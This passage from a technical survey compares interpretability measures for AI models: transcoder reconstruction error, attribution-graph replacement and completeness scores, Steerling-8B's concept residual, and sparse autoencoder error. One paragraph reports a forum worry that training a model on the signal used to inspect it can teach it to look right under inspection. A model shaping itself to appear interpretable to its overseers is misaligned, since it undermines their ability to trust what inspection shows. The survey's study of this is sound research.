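KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)),

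where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to token t. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Like the Sidechannel Independence Score, it needs no correct answers, but it also registers changes in confidence.

### Replacing every MLP

Errors that do little harm at one layer can add up over many layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* on CLIP, an image model that classifies a picture by matching it with written class names. Its vision transformer splits the picture into patches, represents each as a token, and adds a summary token used to produce the final answer.

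On a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the cross-layer transcoder explained about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing only the last MLP gave a KL divergence of about 0.01 and lowered accuracy from 61.65% to 61.31%. Accuracy was 62.08% with the last five of the twelve MLPs replaced, 54.84% with the last nine, and 51.12% with all twelve. On a second dataset, replacing all the MLPs lowered accuracy from 80.42% to 68.90%.

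Most of the loss in accuracy came from the image patches in the early layers. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs for the summary token alone, accuracy on the small photographs stayed at 61.74%. A single overall figure would not show this difference.

Accuracy also gives only a lower limit on how many answers changed. The fall from 61.65% to 51.12% means at least 10.5% of the answers changed. The true share could be much higher, because one wrong answer can replace another, and newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Some answers must also have changed to produce the slight gain with five MLPs replaced.

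For language models, Ameisen and colleagues measured agreement directly, as the share of next tokens on which the replacement model matched the original. The share was about 50% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model. This figure covers only prompts that the original model completed correctly while giving the right token less than 80% probability, so it is also the replacement model's accuracy on those prompts.

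The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text. Removing confident predictions, which are the easiest to reproduce, probably lowered it, and removing the original model's mistakes probably raised it. It is still a poor result for a transcoder with a reconstruction error of 11.5%. One reason is that Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder only on the original model's activations, so it never saw activations altered by earlier errors.

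In the same study, cross-layer transcoders also matched the original model more often than per-layer ones. In the vision model, however, per-layer transcoders were slightly more accurate under full replacement (53.89% versus 51.12%), so the advantage of cross-layer transcoders may not carry over to every kind of network.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with the MLPs' own neurons and found a clear case where a lower FVU did not make a better replacement model. On each token they kept only the most active neurons in a layer, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this at first gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always returning the average.

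They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but their FVU was still substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models.

A further variant added a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. This lowered the neurons' FVU but not their KL divergence, so FVU can improve with no benefit to the model's predictions. In the comparison across models, transcoders generally fell between the two variants on FVU, so whether neurons have higher FVU than transcoders depends on which correction they get.

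Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The linear maps were trained to reduce KL divergence as well as reconstruction error, while standard transcoder training targets only reconstruction and sparsity. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from this difference.

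A lower KL divergence does not make the neurons a better explanation. They were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range, because a neuron often activates weakly on unrelated inputs.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The measures discussed so far are averages over many inputs, but an attribution graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues score each graph by how much of the influence on its output comes from error nodes.

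They start with the graph's edge weights, take their absolute values, and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The result is a matrix A, whose entry for target i and source j is the share of i's input that comes from j. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ gives three-step paths, and so on. The total influence over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

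where I is the identity matrix. The output's row in B gives every node's total influence on the output. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, their rows are averaged in proportion to their probabilities.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node:

R = T / (T + E).

T is the total influence of the tokens on the output, and E is the total influence of the error nodes. In an unpruned graph, T + E = 1, because all influence starts at nodes with no inputs, and only tokens and error nodes have no inputs.

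The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of input that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

C = Σ wᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Here wᵢ is node i's influence on the output (1 for the output itself), and εᵢ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes.

A small graph shows the difference. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half its input from a token and half from a second error node. The token and the second error node then each have an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the output.

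| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its input not from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Token | 0.4 | No inputs |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.2 | No inputs |
| Error node feeding the feature | 0.4 | No inputs |

The replacement score is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40. Completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67. Completeness here counts only nodes that have inputs. Counting the token and the error nodes as fully explained would raise it to 0.79 for the same graph, so anyone publishing a score should state which convention they used.

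### Why longer paths lower the replacement score

Both scores can be understood through a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs with probability equal to that input's share, and it stops when it reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk stops at a token. The completeness score, counting only nodes with inputs, is the fraction of all steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error node.

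Suppose every node along a single chain gets 20% of its input from errors. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but each step multiplies the replacement score by 0.8, so it falls from 0.80 for one step to 0.64 for two, 0.51 for three and 0.41 for four.

For any graph, the two scores are related by

1 − R = L × (1 − C),

where L is the average number of steps in a walk. This holds because a walk can hit at most one error. In the small graph above, L is 1.8 and 1 − C is one third, which gives 0.6 for 1 − R.

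This relation helps interpret the best-known published scores. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. If completeness counts only nodes with inputs, the average walk takes about 2.0 steps in the first graph and 2.9 in the second. If the per-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and its walks stayed the same length, its replacement score would still be only about 0.43. Most of the gap in replacement scores therefore comes from longer walks. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, so the per-layer graph has longer paths there too.

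These four scores seem to describe just two graphs, both for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The team used this prompt, among others, to develop the method. Ameisen and colleagues present the graphs as representative examples and plot averages over 260 other prompts separately, but Shi and colleagues cite the replacement scores as if they were general results for the two kinds of transcoder. The averages also favour cross-layer transcoders, and they improve with the number of features, though the gains shrink.

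A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that removing the errors would preserve the output, because the calculation ignores signs. Suppose the features feeding a node contribute +10 and −10, and an error node contributes +1. The error's share is under 5%, but it supplies the node's entire net input. The score can also overstate the effect of errors. Two errors of +5 and −5 cancel out, but next to a feature contributing +10 they count as half of the input.

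### How pruning adds to the error

A full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and, by default, keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of it. They then prune the edges in a similar way. When they score the pruned graph, every node they dropped counts as error.

They show the effect on a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with the last letters of an acronym, "IASG":

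| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowered completeness by only 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowered it by 0.12. An analyst can recover these losses by restoring the nodes, but can't recover what is lost to the dictionary's own errors. Readers need both the pruned and unpruned scores to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the dictionary and how much from pruning for readability.

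The simplified diagrams in papers usually leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because they had omitted dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report scores for a published diagram that people labelled by hand. It uses 21 features in five groups to show how the open model Gemma-2-2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its completeness is 0.70. Its replacement score is 0.30, which means that 70% of the influence on the answer runs through something the diagram doesn't show.

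Birardi and Paulo also grouped features automatically by how each one responded to several related prompts. This put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups and raised completeness to 0.83 and replacement to 0.53, but it used more than twenty times as many features as the small diagram. A low score does not mean that the small diagram is wrong, since edits based on its labels redirected the model's answer almost as often.

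### Comparing scores across models and dictionaries

Open models now have graph scores higher than those in Anthropic's examples. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders. For two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, it reports a replacement score of about 0.8, a completeness of about 0.95, and 70% to 80% of the variance explained. One GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

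These figures don't show that the open transcoders are better than Anthropic's. The models and prompts differ, and the number of active features per token, which affects every measure here, may differ too. The completeness scores may also follow different conventions. If the 0.95 counts only nodes with inputs, the average walk takes about four steps, twice as many as in the cross-layer example from the 18-layer model. If it also counts tokens and error nodes as fully explained, the average is about three. The variance figures favor Anthropic's transcoders. The open transcoders' FVU of 20% to 30% is about twice the error of the 18-layer model's transcoder, or more, even though their replacement score is higher.

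The measures can also rank dictionaries differently within one model. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and from several transcoders for 30 prompts. Neurons did better on KL divergence than the Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set from Google DeepMind, but these transcoders had higher replacement scores at practical numbers of active features (about 10 to 100 per token). Transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active on each token did not have higher replacement scores than the neurons.

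For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score with FVU, as a measure of reconstruction. That fits, because analysts build the graph with every error added back before they compute the score, so they never see what the model would have predicted without the errors. To support a claim that a dictionary can stand in for the model, an analyst needs the KL divergence or the top-token match with every MLP replaced. The replacement score better supports a claim about how much of one prompt's graph can be traced.

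Draye and colleagues tried to train directly for a better graph score but got unstable, noisy results, so reconstruction error remains the usual training target.

A graph can also score well and still be too complicated to follow. In case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Shi and colleagues cite, Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely.

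## Putting the two shares on one scale

In the results from Ameisen and colleagues for one 18-layer language model, the unexplained part is 11.5% of the activations' variance, 39% of the influence on one answer, or about half of the predicted tokens, depending on the measure. By a fourth measure, a concept model with a Sidechannel Independence Score of 0.80 would have 20% unexplained, which is the share of its answers that change without its side channel. We can't tell from these numbers which of the two models is better explained.

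### Why the printed scores do not compare

| Score | What it is a share of | Usual inputs | Part of the network covered | Does the network run without the unexplained part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidechannel Independence Score | Answers | A test set | One point, just before the last step | Yes |
| Variance explained | Variance of the activations | Tokens of ordinary text | Each layer separately | No |
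| Replacement score | Influence on one output | Prompts that an analyst chose | Every MLP, with attention frozen | No |
| Top-token match under full replacement | Answers | Tokens, sometimes filtered by difficulty | Every MLP, with attention running | Yes |

No exchange rate connects the units, and 10% of the variance may correspond to almost any share of answers.

The inputs differ just as much. Graph scores usually come from short prompts with one clear answer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for example, reports evidence only from short factual prompts on one small model and makes no claim about adversarial prompts or long reasoning. A concept model's score comes from a whole test set, including blurred photographs and borderline cases.

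Coverage matters because a side channel typically joins the concepts just before the last step, so removing it changes one input to one small network. Replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer model changes 18 steps, and each altered step feeds the next.

Removal can also put a network into states that didn't occur in training, making it fail for reasons unrelated to missing information. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that an explanation rest only on interventions the model was trained to handle, a requirement they call validity. A concept model trained to work with a fixed side channel meets this requirement, but an ordinary language model running on transcoder reconstructions doesn't, because it was trained with its own activations.

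The choice of substitute can even reverse a result. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a component whose output is the same non-zero value on every input of a task. Setting that output to zero may wreck the model's performance, while replacing it with the component's output on another input changes nothing.

### Agreement in explained-only mode

The closest thing to a common test is the agreement rate in explained-only mode, which is the share of inputs on which a model gives the same answer with and without its unexplained part. The rate has the same unit for both kinds of model and can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

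For a concept model, the agreement rate is the Sidechannel Independence Score, preferably with the concepts rounded to yes or no.

For a language model, the auditor runs the original model on ordinary text and records its most probable next token at each position. The auditor then runs the model on the same text, replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, without adding the reconstruction errors back, and recomputing the attention patterns. Both runs must use the original text as context at every position. If each model continued from its own predictions, one early difference would change the context for everything after it.

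An attribution graph can't supply this number, because tools such as *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package for building the graphs, include the error nodes.

Choosing a substitute for the error term is simpler here than in a concept model. A transcoder adds a learned constant to its output, and training to minimise squared error sets that constant so that the errors average about zero. Dropping the error term is therefore almost the same as replacing it with its average. Replacing it with errors from other tokens is a useful second version, because it keeps the activations at a more typical size.

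Neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other, so the error interval should come from resampling whole documents.

### What the common test cannot equalise

The number of possible answers still differs. Steerling-8B, the language model discussed below, chooses among about 100,000 tokens, while a concept model may choose between two diagnoses. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that accounts for only part of the difference. For example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 on an evenly split yes-or-no question and about 0.90 on a task where chance agreement is 1%.

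Near ties cause a larger problem. If a language model gives "big" 31% and "large" 30%, a tiny error can flip its top token while changing almost nothing a reader would care about. It takes a much larger error to change the diagnosis of a classifier that gives it 99%. An auditor can reduce this difference by giving the language model multiple-choice questions with as many options as the concept model has classes, or by reporting agreement separately for high- and low-confidence predictions. Either way, the auditor should report KL divergence alongside the agreement rate.

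The comparison is harsher on circuits because their errors compound over layers. Suppose that replacing any one layer leaves the top token unchanged 96% of the time, and that the layers act independently. The top token is then unchanged after all 18 replacements only 48% of the time (0.96¹⁸). Real errors are not independent, since a later layer may correct or amplify an earlier mistake. But the calculation shows that 96% at one layer and 48% over the whole network could describe equally good dictionaries. The fairest report is a curve of agreement against the number of replaced layers, like the accuracy figures that Chatzoudis and colleagues gave for their vision model. The point for the last layer alone is the right one to compare with a side channel.

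High agreement also has limits as evidence. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a language model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly from early layers, could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most probable tokens). An explanation could therefore match the top token while omitting much of what the network computes.

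Agreement also doesn't show that the unexplained part contributes nothing. If the concepts and the side channel are each enough to produce the right answer, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. An auditor can detect this by also running the model with the concepts replaced and the unexplained part intact. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach for circuits. It combines tests that corrupt part of a normal run with tests that restore part of a corrupted one, to distinguish components that can replace each other from components that are all necessary.

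Given these limits, the agreement rate is most useful for comparing two explanations of the same network on the same inputs. Across networks, it supports only a rough ranking.

### Steerling-8B, whose side channel is an error term

One recent model avoids several of the mismatches because both kinds of unexplained part occur in it at the same point. The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. It is a language model with eight billion parameters that writes by filling in masked tokens, one block of 64 at a time. Its 32 layers produce a final hidden state h at each position, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by an output matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

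h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û.

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs chose the concepts before training by having language models tag millions of documents and merging the tags into a library of topics, tones and styles. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that had no labels during training. Small networks called heads take h as input and give every concept a weight between 0 and 1. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute to the sums at each position. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

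Substituting the definition of ε into the formula gives h̄ = h. Unless someone edits a concept, the output matrix receives the same vector it would have received without the concepts. As with the local replacement model, this exact match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the concepts matter.

Only training can give the concepts a real role. Besides predicting tokens, the model learns to detect which labelled concepts occur in each passage. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to reproduce what the known concepts leave over, and a further penalty discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information. Madsen and colleagues also apply dropout to the residual, deleting it at random so that the model learns not to depend on it, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 afterwards. For much of the training, the true concept labels sometimes replace the model's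 predicted ones.

The reconstruction loss adjusts the unknown head but not the transformer beneath it. In effect, the unknown head is a sparse dictionary fitted to the part of h that the concept bottleneck does not capture, and ε is its error term. A circuit analyst would count û as features and only ε as unexplained. Debot and Marra count only supervised concepts as interpretable, so by their rule the side channel is û + ε, which equals h − k̂.

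Guide Labs has changed how it describes this boundary. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) presented an earlier design with no ε, in which every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts, and they interpreted û as the residual. On the released model's software page, Guide Labs calls ε a small correction term. A caption in its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the residual as one of three interpretable components. This can't be right, because the residual is defined as the part that no concept captured.

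### What "concept contribution" counts

The output step is linear, so the logit of any token y splits exactly into three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the row of the output matrix for that token. Write K, U and E for the three terms. Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

averaged over predictions on text that the model has not seen.

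Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, gives the share as "over 84%". The later technical report by Madsen and colleagues gives 85.1% at the end of pretraining, 87.6% after a further stage of training, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. They had also forecast the share from much smaller models. A fit on total computing power predicted 91.5%, but the measured value was 87.6%, so the residual's share was nearly 50% larger than predicted (12.4% rather than 8.5%). A fit that treated model size and data separately predicted 84.4%, which was too low.

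The formula uses absolute values, so opposing terms count towards the share even when they cancel. Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. Concept contribution is 11/12, or 92%, but the logit is 2, and the residual supplies half of it. If the first two terms were +106 and −105, the share would rise to 99.5% with the logit and the residual unchanged.

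A rival token shows what this can do to an answer.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Full logit | Logit without the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | +6 | −5 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Token B | +5 | −3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The full model picks A. Without the residual it picks B, although concept contribution is 92% for A and 100% for B. With the known concepts alone it picks A again, 6 to 5, because the two omitted parts happen to offset each other. Agreement with the full model can therefore rise when an explanation leaves out more, which is a good reason to report the agreement rate for both k̂ alone and k̂ + û.

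The replacement score has the same weakness, since it also takes absolute values. How often terms cancel in Steerling-8B has to be measured. Between the last two training stages, concept contribution rose from 87.6% to 89.3%, but the measure of overlap between known and unknown parts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86, where lower is better. Overlapping parts don't necessarily cancel, but they have more opportunity to, so the higher concept contribution isn't clear evidence of a better explanation.

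The formula also pools known and unknown concepts, so the named concepts could account for most of a total of 89% or very little of it. If the unknown head reconstructed its target perfectly, the share would reach nearly 100% even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing. The unknown head did affect the total in one of Madsen and colleagues' smaller experiments, where compressing its table of concept vectors to save memory lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80 with no change to the concept library.

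An auditor would learn more from an agreement rate than from this share. To compute it, the auditor multiplies k̂ + û by the output matrix at each masked position, takes the top token, and counts how often it matches the model's usual choice. The same calculation with k̂ alone gives the rate for named concepts. Neither calculation needs a second run of the transformer, and errors can't compound, because k̂ and û come after the last layer.

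The comparison should use the same masked text throughout, and the report should state how much of the text was masked, because predicting with little context is a different task. Because this model is trained with residual dropout, removing ε is less of a departure from its training than removing the error term is for most models. The difference is smaller if dropout deletes only some entries of the vector at a position instead of the whole vector, because the output step then hardly ever runs with no residual at all during training.

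### Two trials without the residual

Guide Labs has tried something close to explained-only mode. Its release post reports that dropping the residual from the 8B model had "only a small effect" on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the 84% because it comes from running the model without the residual. But the benchmarks measure accuracy rather than agreement, and small changes in the model's output are less likely to affect a multiple-choice score than open-ended writing.

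In a different trial, described in the technical report, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, without a residual from the start. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for an otherwise similar model that kept the residual. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model without a residual beat chance by a little more than half as much as the other did. Its prediction loss was also worse from the first tokens onwards. Its concept contribution was 100% because there was no third term to count.

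The 0.31 is not direct evidence about the 8B model, which scores 0.70 on the same test with its residual in place. Dropping ε from a finished model also measures how much its answers depend on ε, while training without ε measures how much ε helps a model learn, so both results could easily hold at once. Early in training the concept heads are poor, and the residual lets good information through while they improve. During the 8B model's pretraining, the residual's share of the logit terms fell from 38% to 15%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because they didn't know how the harm from removing it would grow with scale.

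### Whether unlabelled concepts count as explained

The case for counting the unknown concepts as explained is consistency with circuit analysis. Features in a sparse dictionary also have no names during training, and a replacement score counts them all as explained, whether or not anyone has labelled them. Anyone comparing Steerling-8B with an attribution graph should apply the same rule to both.

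Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) offers evidence that many of these concepts can be named afterwards. The method multiplies a concept's vector by the output matrix and lists the tokens the concept promotes most. It found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. Coherence scores computed from the model's representations centred on 0.20 to 0.30 for the unknown concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones, but a language model judging the tokens and labels rated both groups about equally crisp.

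That judge saw the tokens a concept promotes, which are weak evidence of when the concept becomes active. A concept that promotes British spellings might respond to British authors, to formal writing, or to one newspaper's house style. The known concepts have firmer support, because training ties them to labels on passages of text and people checked a sample of the names. Raters who saw characteristic words for a concept gave the library's name 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. They did not rate names for the unknown concepts.

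Madsen and colleagues define a concept as something the model computes with, paired with a description that a person can understand. An unknown concept lacks the description until somebody supplies one and tests it on new text. Strictly, then, each unknown concept should count as explained only once its description passes such a test, and should be weighted by its effect on the output. Until then, û counts as unexplained in any claim about human-readable reasons, and as explained only in a comparison with unlabelled dictionary features.

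### The layers beneath, and the case for building interpretability in

The decomposition begins at h, after all 32 layers have run. It can show that a legal concept raised the logit of "plaintiff", but not how the transformer computed that concept. The concept module holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and most of the rest come before it. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the terms might show that a concept for state capitals raised the logit of "Austin", but the step from Dallas to Texas would happen in the earlier layers. An attribution graph is meant to trace such steps, so a share of 89% at the last step and a lower replacement score over a whole network measure different things.

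Ismail and colleagues extend the explanation to the input by estimating how sensitive each concept is to each input token. This can identify the words behind a concept, but not the computation that connects them. Madsen and colleagues are explicit that they offer a guarantee about particular kinds of attribution and don't claim that people can understand the entire model. This limit matters when Guide Labs describes every generated token as traceable or proposes the model for audits, as in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026).

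The builders' case starts from a weakness in explaining models after training. Standard training rewards only correct predictions, so it doesn't push a network to arrange its computation in units that people can name. Madsen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that networks with nearly equal accuracy can yield contradictory explanations. Fixing the concept library in advance at least gives every training run the same vocabulary, though two runs could still use a concept differently.

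The other half of the argument is about control. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that changing two directions at once in an ordinary model may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B's last step, the effects must add because the logits are a sum. Madsen and colleagues also require that an interpretable model's unattributed remainder be reported, and ε makes it easy to compute.

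A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, replies that the design is basically a sparse autoencoder placed before the output step. The post objects to the loss that aligns the autoencoder with labelled concepts, because training a model on the signal people use to inspect it can teach the model to look right under inspection. It warns that the named concepts might then have no causal effect on the model's decisions.

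The comparison with a sparse autoencoder fits the unknown concepts well, but it fits the known ones less well because they are learned from labels. As worded, the worry about causal effect does not hold for the last step, because changing a known concept's weight there, with everything else fixed, changes the logits by a calculable amount. A stronger version of the objection is that the transformer could select a word in its middle layers and then produce an h that points to that word. The concept terms would then describe the chosen word accurately, for example as a database keyword, without having caused the choice.

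One of Madsen and colleagues' tests supports the concern about the lower layers. Near the end of pretraining, when concept contribution was about 85%, they tried to steer the model's output by adding concept vectors to the hidden states inside the transformer. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues associate this failure with rarer concepts and attribute it to not having steered the model this way during training. They later added such steering to training, and the average steering scores improved.

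## Finding out what the unexplained part contains

An agreement rate counts the answers that change without the unexplained part, but it doesn't show what that part contains. It could contain noise that the rest of the network ignores, concepts missing from the explanation, copies of concepts the explanation already names, or steps of the computation that match no concept. A longer concept list or a larger dictionary may supply missing concepts, but it does nothing about copies, which can keep a concept active after someone switches off its named version.

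### Linear and nonlinear dictionary error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split a dictionary's error into a part that depends linearly on the activation and a part that doesn't. They fit the matrix W that best predicts the error e from the activation a:

e = Wa + n.

Here Wa is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error.

The split is informative because different failures produce different kinds of error. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for infectious mononucleosis. The part of the activation that represents it ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover that part as long as its direction doesn't overlap much with the dictionary's existing features. If the dictionary has the feature but activates it on the wrong tokens, the error depends on the thresholds in the dictionary's encoder, which a linear map can't reproduce.

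Engels and colleagues tested public dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the maps on 150,000 activations and scoring them on 97,000 others. They summarize the linear share of the error vector as about half, but it ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. The reconstructions were also about 10% too short, which by itself would produce some linear error. Shortening alone does not explain the predicted errors, however, because it would produce errors that point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

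The length of the error was even easier to predict. Engels and colleagues report in their summary that a linear formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in squared length. Across most dictionaries the figure was 70% to 95%, with worse results in the first and last few layers. They explain this with missing features that lie nearly at right angles to one another, so that the squared length of their sum is approximately the sum of their squared strengths. If a feature always has strength s when it is active, it always adds s², and a linear formula that gives its direction a weight of s produces exactly that amount.

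The nonlinear error seems to limit how far larger dictionaries can reduce the total error. In the middle layers, where there were the most dictionaries to compare, it stayed at about the same share of the variance as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For illustration, one dictionary might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, made up of 10 percentage points of linear error and 10 of nonlinear error. A larger one might leave 14%, with 4 points linear and still 10 nonlinear. In some other layers the nonlinear share fell somewhat with size, and allowing more active features also reduced it. The total error appeared to level off above the nonlinear error, so even a very large dictionary would probably leave some linear error too.

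Engels and colleagues suggest that the error consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned, a dense component that no short list of features can express, and mistakes the dictionary introduces when it approximates the features it has. They think the linear part is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part is mostly introduced mistakes. To check this, they treated a dictionary's own reconstructions as activations, because they knew every feature in them. They then added noise to stand in for the dense component and, separately, for introduced mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The same check failed on artificial activations built from random vectors, so the method relies on something about how real features are arranged.

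Direct tests of the two parts support the same conclusion, but the differences are small. A new dictionary trained on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error. The linear-error dictionary's features also scored about five points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

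Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but used a slower search to pick the features for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This result fits less well with the idea of introduced mistakes, because a better search should have reduced the nonlinear error if the encoder was choosing the wrong features or strengths. The problem is more likely to be the directions themselves, or structure that a sparse sum can't express.

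### Missing features and weakened ones

Dictionaries trained on a narrow subject provide separate evidence that part of the error consists of missing concepts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 activations from medical text alone, with dictionary sizes matching those of a public general-purpose set. The medical autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose ones, and the error they left was smaller and more purely nonlinear. Narrowing the subject should not have reduced the linear error if no dictionary could learn it. The training text was mostly exam questions in a uniform format, which may have made the task easier.

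O'Neill and colleagues also cite an example from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The missing concepts are probably the rarer ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four dictionary designs on artificial data with known features. In the more varied of two settings, three designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss most of the concepts, including rare ones that matter for safety.

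The error can also contain part of a feature that the dictionary does have. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that sparse autoencoders underestimate features that share dimensions with others. The underestimate grows with the amount of sharing, and some features vanish completely. If a feature's true strength is 10 and the dictionary's estimate is 8, the other 2 units go into the error. An auditor who finds "plural subject" in an error term may therefore have found part of a feature already in the dictionary rather than a missing concept.

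### Comparing errors with random vectors

If dictionary errors were random noise, they should change the model's predictions no more than other random noise of the same size. Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replacing the residual stream at one layer with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the true activation. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Correcting for the reconstructions' smaller norm didn't remove the gap. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

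The result puzzled many researchers, and Gurnee suggested that dictionaries might be missing important parts of what the model represents. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as the random points, but others did far more. Rare tokens were no more likely than common ones to have a large gap.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points were an unfair comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a vector with a completely random direction has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and later layers presumably respond more to the directions that vary. They therefore compared the error with the difference between two other vectors, scaled to the error's length. In one version both vectors were real activations,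 and in another both were random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Most of the gap disappeared, and almost none remained at layer 6, but some other layers still showed a difference that Lee and Heimersheim could not explain.

These results show that the errors are not spread evenly over all directions, which rules out the simplest kind of noise. They also weaken the case that the errors carry important content. The difference between two unrelated activations contains nothing about the current text, yet it did about as much harm as the dictionary's error. So the amount of damage from removing an error can't show that the error held information about the prompt.

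### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

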